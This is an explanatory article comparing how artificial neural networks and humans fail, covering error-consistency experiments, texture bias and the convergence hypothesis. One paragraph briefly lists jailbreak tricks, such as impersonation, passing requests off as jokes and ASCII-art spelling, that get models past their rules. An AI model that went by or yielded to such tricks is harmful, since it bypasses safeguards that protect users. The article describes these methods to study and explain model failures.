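# Failure modes of artificial neural networks compared with those of human cognition

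## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They can recognise objects in photographs and read medical scans. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that answer questions and write software. Psychologists and computer scientists have compared the mistakes networks make with human ones, partly to find out whether networks work as brains do and partly because people who rely on a system need some idea of when it will go wrong.

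Some argue that networks fail in more ways than human brains do, and less predictably, because engineers build networks to many designs, whereas all human brains share roughly one. On this view, people make broadly the same kinds of errors and can understand one another's because their brains are alike. David Berreby gave an example in Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015): when somebody sees the face of Jesus in a piece of toast, other people understand the mistake because they have the same mental equipment for seeing.

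### The claim and its parts

The claim runs together four questions that researchers can test separately:

- Do networks differ from one another in how they fail?
- Do they differ from one another more than people do?
- Do they fail differently from people?
- Are their failures harder to foresee?

Researchers assess variety among networks by comparing networks with one another. To claim that this variety exceeds the variety among people, they must also compare people with one another, and to claim that networks fail in unhuman ways, they must compare networks with people. "More ways" refers to breadth of failure, the number of different kinds of failure a population of systems shows. "Less predictably" refers to how well an observer can predict which inputs a system will fail on. An invented example with three people, three networks and six test items shows how much the results of these comparisons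 can differ.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| Ben | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| Carla | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| Network P | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Network Q | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Network R | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |

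Each person and each network gets four of the six items right, so accuracy alone does not distinguish the two groups. Any two people share one error, while the networks share all of theirs and so are more uniform as a group, but no network makes a mistake that any person makes. If Q instead failed on items 1 and 2, and R on items 3 and 4, the networks would have no errors in common and would vary more than the people do, but Q's errors would match Ana's exactly.

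Foreseeability is a separate matter because it depends on what the observer knows. In the table as printed, Ana could not guess the networks' errors from her own, but an engineer who had tested P would know where Q and R fail. After the change, testing P would not help the engineer predict the errors of Q and R.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) made a real comparison like the one in the printed table. It tested sixteen image-recognition networks and a group of people on the same pictures and measured error consistency, which is how often two decision makers are right and wrong on the same items, after correcting for chance. The networks' errors overlapped with each other more than people's errors did, but the overlap between networks and people was little above chance. Those networks are now old, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026)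 tested architectures that the earlier study had not. Some came closer to people than others, but none came close to matching people as well as people matched each other.

The table simplifies by giving each network one fixed result per item. A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separated the consistent part of models' errors from the inconsistent part. As models became more capable, their errors grew more consistent on easy tasks and tended to grow less consistent on hard ones. An observer may be able to learn where a model makes consistent errors, but can learn only how often to expect inconsistent ones.

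### What can vary between networks

A network consists of simple processing units, loosely inspired by nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers detect faces or whole objects. The network learns these responses during training, without anyone programming them. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight, and an algorithm changes the weights in response to the network's mistakes to improve its performance.

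A network's architecture is how many layers it has, what they compute and how they connect. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an entire image. A transformer, the architecture behind most leading systems today, uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the input most relevant to the output, such as the words that most affect a sentence's meaning. The training data are the examples the network learns from. The training objective is the score that training is meant to improve, such as how often the network correctly names the object in a photograph or how well it predicts the next word of a text.

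"Design" could mean any of these. The argument from a shared human design is mainly about architecture, but two networks with different architectures may learn from similar text and end up with the same gaps. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, trace the uneven abilities of current systems to their data. Text records what people concluded but seldom how they monitored their own work or changed their approach, so networks trained on text acquire those abilities poorly. They present this as a thesis and propose a research programme to collect the missing data. If they are right, networks of many architectures should share some weaknesses that people lack. The printed table shows this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that varied designs produce varied failures.

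### Terms for failures

A failure mode is a kind of error that recurs under specific conditions. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025, GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to build a web page for practising chess endgames with a mate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for the board and its draggable pieces, but most often they supplied invalid positions, such as one in which Black was already in check with White to play. The researchers noted that a novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least verify that the exercise worked. They allowed that later releases might well get this particular task right, but they were concerned with the broader failure mode of leaving out a key component of a complex job that is otherwise done well.

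An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a system err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists known cases, including stop signs that vision systems classified as speed-limit signs. Because someone searched for the error, an adversarial example shows that a failure is possible but not how often it would occur without deliberate alteration. When an input made to fool one system also fools another, researchers call this transfer. Testing for transfer is one way to find out whether two networks share a weakness.

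Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals and used in another, and a wildlife classifier applied to pictures from new cameras. Xu and colleagues point out that the term has no clear meaning for people, since nobody can list the contents of a lifetime's experience. They instead grade distorted images by how much each distortion lowers human accuracy. This puts people and networks on one scale, but the scale is based on human performance, so a picture that people find easy counts as a small shift even if it is unlike anything the network has processed.

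A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated norm, such as logic or probability. With the availability heuristic, for example, people judge how common something is by how easily instances come to mind, so after a week of news about a plane crash, many overestimate the danger of flying. Such a bias is a human failure mode, and because it is systematic, someone who knows about it can often predict which questions will trigger it.

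### The intuitive view

Many people who use language models have the impression that the models make strange errors. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe this impression in their January 2025 essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They argue that human errors tend to occur at the edges of what a person knows. These errors cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and their frequency varies with tiredness and distraction. A person who can't do calculus is also likely to say so when asked about it. Language model errors, in their account, have none of these features. They occur at seemingly random times and are spread evenly across subjects, so a model may be no more likely to make a calculus mistake than to claim that cabbages eat goats. The model also sounds as confident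 when it is wrong as when it is right.

Schneier and Sanders' concern is practical. Casinos rotate dealers because people who repeat a task for too long make mistakes, and surgical teams write on the correct limb and count their instruments for similar reasons. These checks work because people knew roughly where errors would occur. For language models, Schneier and Sanders suggest either training that penalises unintelligible mistakes more heavily, so that the remaining ones look more human, or new checks that suit machines. One such check is to ask the same question many times in different words, which would try a person's patience, and combine the answers.

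They concede that many model failures have human parallels. Small changes of wording can produce very different answers from a model, but pollsters see the same effect in people. Models guess familiar place names such as "America" when the question is about a less familiar place, which may be a version of the availability heuristic. Some models lose track of facts in the middle of long documents, as people perhaps do. Swindlers use several of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else or passing a request off as a joke. Other tricks would not work on people, such as spelling out words as pictures made of keyboard symbols, which one group of researchers used to get answers to dangerous questions.

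The essay relies on examples and experience and does not count how errors are spread across subjects. Later studies have tested its clustering claim by examining whether failures can be predicted. Whether failures are "seemingly random" also depends on the observer as much as on the system. Mineault and colleagues share the intuition and call the chess failure alien, but they note that machine-learning systems trained to predict when other such systems will succeed have made notable progress. If a trained predictor can find a pattern where a person sees none, the failures have an order that human intuition misses. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) bases its economic theory on a more careful version of the same impression, in which errors are "local" and "opaque": a model answers one prompt correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly, and the user cannot tell beforehand which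 it will get right. This description allows for reliable and unreliable regions that a user might learn to find.

More recent evidence also strengthens the case that people and models make similar kinds of error. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. They searched for short programs that would reproduce the wrong answers of people and of reasoning models, and found them for about half of the errors in each group. In both groups, the reconstructed rules tended to be too simple, to fit only part of the evidence, or to link unrelated features of the puzzle. This similarity covers only the errors that the programs reproduced, and it does not mean that people and models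 fail on the same puzzles.

Schneier and Sanders do not compare networks with one another. Everything they say about people and machines could be true even if all language models failed in the same places. In that case, the argument from varied designs would fail, while the intuitive view would still hold.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can give a reason to expect more variety among networks than among brains, and can state what must be true for that reason to be sound, but it cannot determine how large the difference is in existing systems. Experimenters measure it by giving people and networks the same items and changing one condition at a time, which is the most direct way to learn whether they fail alike and why. Making the same errors does not prove that they work the same way, just as two sorting algorithms, in an example from Geirhos and colleagues, produce identical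 output by different steps. Laboratory conditions can also mislead, as with networks cited by Koh and colleagues that withstood artificially corrupted images but not a change from one collection of images to another.

Measurements across many models can establish how often networks get the same questions wrong, on a larger scale than experiments with a few models allow. But they only compare networks with each other unless people have answered the same questions.

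Field records, such as accident reports and incident databases, cover failures with real consequences, under conditions that no test designer chose. They are needed because tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". But these records contain only the failures that somebody noticed and reported. They seldom include how many times the system worked, or how a person would have done in its place.

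## The theoretical argument from a shared human design

The view that varied designs produce varied failures rests on an argument that joins evolutionary biology to ideas about artificial minds. Different authors supply its steps, which fit together as follows:

1. In a species that reproduces sexually, complex biological adaptations must be nearly universal.
2. The machinery of the human mind consists of such adaptations, so human minds occupy a small region of the space of possible minds.
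3. Evolution's constraint does not bind engineers, so networks can differ from one another far more than human minds do.
4. How a system fails depends on its design.
5. Networks therefore fail in more ways than people do, and less predictably.

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that complex adaptations are nearly universal and that the mind is made of them. Their paper was about personality, not machine failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) made the same biological argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, and added the claims about possible minds and about engineers in related writing on the risks of AI.

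Writers rarely defend the link between a system's design and how it fails. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, come close to stating it when they attribute people's ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. They propose copying selected features of the brain, partly because people already have experience with human-like intelligence. They also warn that design does not determine everything, since even genetically identical twins can lead very different lives.

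### Why complex adaptations are nearly universal

Tooby and Cosmides asked how there can be a single human nature when every person, identical twins aside, has a unique set of genes. They argued that a complex organ needs hundreds or thousands of genes working together, and that sexual reproduction gives each child a random half of each parent's genes. If the genes for the organ differed from person to person, reproduction would keep breaking up the combination that makes it work.

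If a share p of the population carries each of n necessary genes, independently of the others, the chance that one person has them all is pⁿ. In Yudkowsky's example, six genes each have a frequency of 10%, so one person in a million has all six. Even with a hundred genes at 99% each, only about 37% of people would have the full set. Natural selection therefore does little to spread a gene that depends on others until those others are common. Complex machinery has to evolve in small steps, with each gene spreading through most of the population before the next can build on it.

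This allows a great deal of genetic variety, which Tooby and Cosmides explain by disease. Parasites adapt to the proteins of their hosts, so individuals benefit from having different proteins from their neighbours. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The termites that eat the wooden house cannot move into the brick one, but a person who lives in any of the houses could find their way around the other two.

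The argument has exceptions. Men and women differ in many coordinated ways, but everyone carries nearly all the genes for both designs, and a genetic switch determines which set becomes active. Single genes can also vary usefully, as with the ability to digest milk in adulthood. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a gene can spread even when only a fifth of the population carries another gene it depends on, because it still helps a fifth of the time. The pressure towards uniformity is therefore strong for machinery that needs hundreds of genes, such as the basic layout of the visual system, but weak for traits that a few genes can alter.

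People with the same innate machinery can also perform differently. Tooby and Cosmides themselves expected perceptual abilities, memory and specific deficits to vary. They suggested imagining identical brains, each with 10,000 microscopic injuries in random places and a few larger ones. If human brains vary in this way, people should mostly share the same kinds of failure but differ in how severe each one is, and an occasional person should fail in a way that others do not. Experience adds variety too, because the same innate mechanisms can produce different behaviour in different surroundings.

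### How uniform human failure is

Visual illusions offer a test because they are errors that recur under known conditions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line that ends in arrowheads looks shorter than an equally long line whose end pieces point the other way. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966), in *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception*, measured the illusion in more than a dozen societies and found large differences in its strength. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) reviewed these data in *The Weirdest People in the World?* and reported that American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when the one with arrowheads was about a fifth longer. The illusion hardly affected San foragers of the Kalahari. One explanation is that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to interpret such angles as near and far corners.

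*Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) disputes both the finding and the explanation. Amir and Firestone point out that the illusion occurs in several animal species, in blind people who explore the figure by touch, and in children tested soon after surgery gave them sight. It also occurs in versions without straight lines or corners. If they are right, the illusion comes from the shared design. The older account implies instead that people with the same brain architecture fail differently because they learned from different surroundings, much as two networks with the same architecture can fail differently because their training data differed.

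People within a single society differ in how strongly illusions affect them, but it is still unclear whether someone who is more susceptible to one illusion is generally more susceptible to others. Grzeczkowski, Clarke and colleagues (2017), in *About Individual Differences in Vision*, tested the same people on six illusions and found a significant correlation in only one of the fifteen possible pairs. Cretenoud, Karimpur and colleagues (2019) then found that variants of the same illusion did correlate, even when they differed in colour or orientation. Makowski and colleagues (2023), however, varied the strength of each illusion and reported a general factor of sensitivity across ten illusions. The weak correlations between different illusions are what one would expect from many small, unrelated differences between otherwise similar brains.

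Some differences between people are of kind and not only of degree. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) showed about 1,400 people a photograph of a dress that had become famous online. Of these, 57% described the dress as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, and most of the rest as blue and brown. A common explanation is that viewers make different assumptions about the light falling on the dress. People with the same visual machinery therefore disagreed about an ordinary photograph that nobody had designed to divide them.

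Brain injuries provide more direct evidence of a shared layout. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain causes blindness in the opposite half of the visual field. Damage to the right parietal lobe often leaves patients unaware of things on their left. Zihl, von Cramon and Mai (1983) described a woman who could no longer see movement after damage to both sides of her brain. Tea flowing into a cup looked frozen to her. Neurologists can often infer the site of an injury from the symptoms, which would be impossible if each brain were arranged differently.

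But even the layout varies somewhat. Knecht, Dräger and colleagues (2000) found that language depended mainly on the right hemisphere in 4% of strongly right-handed people and 27% of strongly left-handed people. Injuries also show what happens when part of the brain stops working, which is weak evidence about the mistakes healthy people make. Two people may lose the same ability after the same kind of stroke even if they had made different errors on earlier tests.

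These findings support a moderate version of the claim about people, that they share many failure modes but can differ considerably in how large their errors are and which items they get wrong.

### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Aaron Sloman (1984) proposed that researchers map the many ways minds can differ instead of looking for one line between things with minds and things without. He expected the map to contain many sharp breaks, because a system may have or lack a whole mechanism. The claim that human minds are nearly alike comes from the evolutionary argument and does not follow from Sloman's proposal. Yudkowsky combined that argument with the idea of a space of minds when he pictured all of humanity as a tiny dot within a vast volume, and he concluded that people should not generalise about AI systems as though they formed a natural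 class.

*Mind design space*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone can confidently predict a good deal about a stranger, for instance that the stranger feels anger and sadness, has the usual senses and speaks a language. People make these predictions without noticing because the minds around them share the same evolved features. These traits are very general, though, and someone who predicts them correctly may still have no idea which exam question the stranger will get wrong.

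The size of the space of possible minds is hard to measure. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats all minds as software and offers a proof that there are infinitely many of them. But if every distinct program counts separately, two minds that differ only in one stored telephone number are two points in the space. An infinite number of designs could therefore show very little variety in behaviour. Calling the human region "tiny" in a sense that bears on failure requires a measure of distance that tracks how systems fail, and the picture of a dot in a large volume does not provide one.

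The claim that engineers have more freedom than evolution is easier to defend. Tooby and Cosmides observed that if one part of an engine changes radically, the whole engine stops unless other parts change to match. Random mutation almost never produces all the matching changes at once, whereas engineers routinely make them together. Yudkowsky made the same exception for human inventions when a reader asked about them, since designers can change many things together.

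A more recent statement of this view is *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person who had seen only birds might expect every flying machine to flap its wings. Similarly, knowing that a nerve cell needs about a millisecond to recover after firing would not help someone predict the speed of a transistor, which can switch hundreds of billions of times a second. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that one can still learn something about aerodynamics from a bird.

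That concession matters for failure because different designs can fail in the same way when they face the same physical problem. Birds and aeroplanes generate lift in the same air, and both can stall when the angle of the wing to the airflow becomes too steep. Design affects failure only where the task leaves room for different solutions. In recognition tasks, for example, if photographs are so blurred that a 3 and an 8 look identical, every system will make mistakes on them, whatever its architecture.

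### The networks that engineers build

Engineers can build very different networks, but they do not necessarily do so. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka (2025) compared recent language models whose designs had been published openly and remarked on how similar their structure still was to that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Developers had kept the basic arrangement of stacked transformer layers. They had changed how the models encode word order, made attention more efficient and, in many cases, divided some layers into "experts", only a few of which process any given word.

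The training data overlap too. In a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Stefan Baack (2024) examined 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 64% were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Leading developers now disclose little about their data, so the present overlap is hard to establish, but they still rely heavily on the public web. The models' training objectives are also similar. Most language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and further training then rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Some also learn from the output of other models, so one model's mistakes can pass directly to another.

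This clustering has practical causes. Large training runs are expensive, so developers have good reason to keep a design that works and change it gradually. Chips and software suited to transformers also make unfamiliar designs harder to try. The result resembles the gradual change that Tooby and Cosmides described in evolution, although the cause is different and constrains designs less. A better architecture could spread through the industry within a few years, whereas a species cannot replace its brain design that quickly.

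How much networks vary also depends on which ones an observer counts. Ten leading chatbots form a much narrower group than all networks in use, which include convolutional networks that analyze medical scans, systems that forecast the weather and models that predict the shapes of proteins. Someone choosing between chatbots doesn't need to consider how a weather model fails, but a regulator responsible for many industries might need to consider the whole range.

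A shared architecture does not guarantee shared failures. A transformer trained on protein sequences makes different mistakes from one trained on English. Even networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start training can behave differently when conditions change. Similar published designs are therefore a reason to expect shared errors, but they don't show how many errors are shared.

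### The convergence hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different designs develop more similar representations as they improve. Representations are the patterns of numbers that a network produces internally for each input. The researchers propose that these patterns are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality that gave rise to the data. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

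Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by giving both the same set of items and noting, for each item, which others each network placed closest to it. The score is the average share of these nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. The researchers also compared vision models with language models by giving pictures to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models. Better language models tended to match vision models more closely, although the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know whether this indicated strong alignment with some noise or a poor match with much left to explain.

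"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggested three reasons why neural networks might converge on similar representations. A network that must perform many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from than one that performs a few. Larger networks can represent more of the possible solutions, so two of them are more likely to find the same good one. Training also favours simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well, and the researchers expected this preference to strengthen with network size.

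A mathematical model of an idealised world shows what the networks might converge on. Suppose that a and b are two observations, P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs, and P(a,b) is how often they occur close together. Their pointwise mutual information is

log [P(a,b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This quantity is positive when a and b occur together more often than chance would produce. Under simplifying assumptions, the higher it is, the more similarly a and b will be represented by networks that learn to distinguish pairs that occur together from pairs that do not. Networks that learn from pictures and networks that learn from words would then arrive at the same structure, provided that both kinds of data record the same events without loss. Huh and colleagues recognised that real data do not meet this condition, since pictures and words can each express things that the other cannot. They also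 noted that researchers may produce some of the similarity between networks by favouring designs that resemble human thinking.

Later work has both supported and weakened the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples to learn from. This would be very difficult unless the models organised text in similar ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed that networks can produce the same output by very different internal means. It compared networks that generated the same image, some trained in the standard way and others bred through an open-ended process in which people chose the images they liked. Altering single weights tended to change the picture in meaningful ways in the bred networks,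 but to distort it in the conventionally trained ones. The example is small, but it shows that systems that agree on a test can still respond differently when conditions change.

Two critiques from 2026 question the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing meaningful in common. The paper corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the items. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall structure of representations then disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items were neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave*, by Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, questioned how much that agreement means for pictures and text. The original comparison had used only about a thousand items, and the match weakened considerably when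 the search for neighbours covered millions. The remaining match reflected broad categories more than fine detail, and newer language models did not continue the trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

The loss of fine detail is especially relevant to failure. Two networks may both represent dogs as similar to other dogs and different from lorries, yet confuse different pairs of breeds. Their similarity score would be high if it were based on broad categories, even though they would misidentify breeds in different photographs. The hypothesis also covers only what networks represent, not how they use it, so two networks with the same representation could still give different answers.

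Convergence could nonetheless produce common errors if networks learn from data with the same gaps. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, networks of many designs may learn to associate cows with grass and miss a cow on a beach. Studies that compare language models' answers find that their errors often coincide, which is stronger evidence of common errors than the similarity of their representations. If networks were converging on reality, and on human perception along with it, their errors should also become fewer and more human-like. But networks could become more similar to one another without becoming more like people if they are converging on the peculiarities of web data.

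### The inference that holds

Evolution keeps human brains close to one plan, engineers can vary the design of networks freely, and design has some influence on failure. Networks could therefore fail in a wider variety of ways than people do. Showing that existing networks do so requires a further premise, that they differ from one another more than people do in the features that cause errors. Shared data, objectives and architectures are reasons to doubt this premise for leading language models, but the critiques of the convergence hypothesis are reasons not to reject it outright.

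The conclusion about predictability needs separate support. People can often anticipate one another's mistakes by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works poorly for a network whose design is unlike their own, but the difficulty comes from the network's difference from people, not from variation among networks.

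## Experiments in which people and networks classify the same images

Image recognition is well suited to comparing people and networks because researchers can give both the same pictures and the same list of possible answers, then compare which pictures each gets wrong. The errors of some recent models are much more similar to people's than those of networks from 2020 were.

### How error consistency works

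Two observers who are each right about 95% of pictures will agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never make the same mistake. The raw rate of agreement therefore depends heavily on accuracy. Error consistency (κ) corrects for this. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for measuring agreement between two raters, such as two doctors diagnosing the same patients.

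Suppose one observer is right on a share p1 of the pictures and another on a share p2. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on p1·p2 of the pictures and both wrong on (1 − p1)(1 − p2). The overlap to expect by chance is the sum:

expected = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

The observed overlap is the share of pictures that both observers got right or both got wrong. Error consistency compares the two:

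κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means the observers' errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. A negative κ means they tend to fail on different pictures.

In a test with silhouettes, which Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people were right 75% of the time on average and networks 54%. The expected overlap is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52. If a person and a network with these accuracies had an observed overlap of 0.60, κ would be 0.08 / 0.48, or about 0.17. With 200 pictures, the counts would be:

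| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 89 |
| Only the person right | 69 | 61 |
| Only the network right | 27 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 31 |

The two accuracies also limit κ, which can reach 1 only if they are equal. The person in this example is right on 150 pictures and the network on 108, so the person must be right on at least 42 that the network gets wrong. Their overlap therefore cannot exceed 0.79, and κ cannot exceed about 0.56.

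Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to interpret κ when two observers are equally accurate. If one observer copied some of the other's results and produced the rest independently, κ would equal the share copied.

### Sixteen standard networks and one modelled on the brain

The 2020 comparison used answers that ten people had given in an earlier laboratory experiment. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures included 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ordinary photographs served as a baseline, but only two people had judged those.

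The sixteen networks were standard convolutional designs, from AlexNet (2012) to much deeper successors. All had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. These networks choose among 1,000 narrow labels, so the researchers grouped the labels into the same 16 categories, for example by combining all the dog breeds into "dog". The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's pathway for recognising objects. It is recurrent and passes activity through the same layers several times, whereas the other networks process a picture in a single pass.

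Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331 on the cue-conflict pictures. ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, scored 0.068 with people, and CORnet-S scored 0.066. The two networks scored 0.711 with each other, the value expected if CORnet-S had copied 71% of ResNet-50's results. Networks also agreed with one another more than people did on the line drawings and the silhouettes. The best-matched pair of networks on the line drawings scored 0.793, although one had 121 layers and the other 18, and their layers were connected differently.

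These results are evidence against the idea that diverse architectures produce diverse failures. CORnet-S departed from the usual design more than any other network in the test, yet its errors were close to those of ResNet-50. All seventeen networks had the same training data, which may explain the similarity, but the experiment did not vary the data to test this. The range of designs was also narrow by today's standards, since it included no transformers.

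The gap in accuracy between people and networks limits how high κ between them can be. On the cue-conflict pictures, people named the object's shape correctly about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%. This kept κ from rising above about 0.12, so ResNet-50's 0.068 was more than half of the maximum. On the line drawings, where people averaged 87% and networks 23%, the limit was below 0.1. The low scores therefore largely reflect the networks' failures on many pictures that people found easy. That is a real difference from people, but it doesn't establish that equally accurate networks would fail on different pictures than people do. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S were equally accurate, so no such limit applied to their κ of 0.711.

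The silhouettes gave a fairer comparison because the accuracies were closer. On these images, networks that did better on ImageNet also matched people better. On the line drawings and cue-conflict pictures, they matched people no better than other networks did, and on ordinary photographs they matched people less well.

People may make random errors because they look away or press the wrong key, whereas these networks always give the same answer for the same image. Random errors lower κ between people, so their systematic errors may overlap more than 0.331 suggests. The networks' errors were more alike than the people's, but this may be partly because the networks respond consistently.

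### Shape and texture

Many of these networks shared a failure mode on the cue-conflict pictures, a bias towards texture over shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues created the pictures for a 2019 study, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. One picture shows the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always call it a cat, but a standard network is more likely to call it an elephant.

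Shape bias is the share of answers that name an image's shape, out of all answers that name either its shape or its texture. People score about 96%, while ResNet-50 scored 21%. The errors of a network with a low shape bias look strange to people, but they are often predictable. For instance, such a network is likely to misclassify an object with an unusual surface.

Training data can change how much a network relies on shape rather than texture. Geirhos and colleagues compared three networks with the same architecture, trained on different amounts of restyled pictures in which texture no longer revealed the object. Their shape biases were 21%, 35% and 81%, and their κ with people was 0.068, 0.098 and 0.195. Some of the rise in κ may come from accuracy alone, because the study counted the shape as the right answer. A network that relied more on shape therefore also came closer to human accuracy,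 which allows a higher κ.

Shape bias is also an incomplete measure of how closely a network resembles people. It is calculated only from answers that match an image's shape or texture, so a network could score highly by naming the shape in a few images and giving nonsense answers for the rest.

### A larger benchmark and its error bars

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 sets of altered pictures. They collected 85,120 judgements from 90 people and published them as a benchmark called model-vs-human. Five sets used a single alteration, such as turning photographs into sketches, while the other twelve applied distortions such as blur or noise at various strengths.

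The 52 networks differed in architecture, training objective and amount of training data, but most made similar errors. Self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels, behaved much like networks trained on labelled pictures. One group of self-supervised networks did better with noise and low contrast because they trained on altered pictures, not because of their training objective. Ordinary networks trained on pictures altered in the same way performed just as well.

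The amount of training data had a clearer effect. Networks trained on ten to a thousand times more images often made errors more like those of people, though a gap in error consistency remained. The best networks matched or beat human accuracy on most of the image sets.

Klein and colleagues later checked how far chance could explain these results. They resampled the existing data thousands of times and recalculated κ each time to estimate how much the scores would vary with a different selection of pictures. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them. But the range of plausible scores for each network overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between networks could be due to chance. The researchers found the same problem in Brain-Score, a ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain. A version of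 CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, came first for error consistency, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

This weakens claims that one architecture fails more like people than another, but not the broad contrast between people and networks. Small experiments are especially unreliable. In simulations with 400 pictures, Klein and colleagues found that the plausible range for κ was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and networks in the 2021 benchmark. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy of around 75%. Above 90%, observers make too few errors to compare, and if one observer makes none, κ is 0 whatever the other does.

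The level of agreement between people, which serves as the ceiling for networks, also varies with the pictures. Xu and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's human answers and found that people agreed much less about pictures so distorted that they were close to guessing. People therefore share errors mainly when a picture still contains enough information that they can use in similar ways. A network that falls short of this ceiling on easy distortions could reach it on extreme ones simply because people agree less with each other there.

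κ also records only whether an answer was right. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a network mistakes the same bear for an oven, κ counts the two as agreeing. To someone trying to understand or anticipate errors, the first looks reasonable and the second bizarre. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured agreement on the wrong answer itself, and on moderately distorted pictures several networks came close to the level found between people.

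### Blurring the pictures

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the remaining gap to differences in what people and networks can see. The study started from Imagen, a Google image generator that other researchers had adapted to classify images. Imagen had achieved a κ of 0.31 with people, the highest then reported on the benchmark. One explanation was that learning to generate images had made its vision more like people's.

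But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures the same way for a non-generative CLIP model. Its κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and blurring the pictures raised it to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. The model's shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the human level, without any retraining. Blur also brought almost all the other networks they tested closer to people.

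The likely reason is that people see little fine detail in 200 milliseconds. The eye's optics blur an image slightly, and early stages of visual processing filter it further, especially when the view is brief. The networks had been receiving detail that the people could not use.

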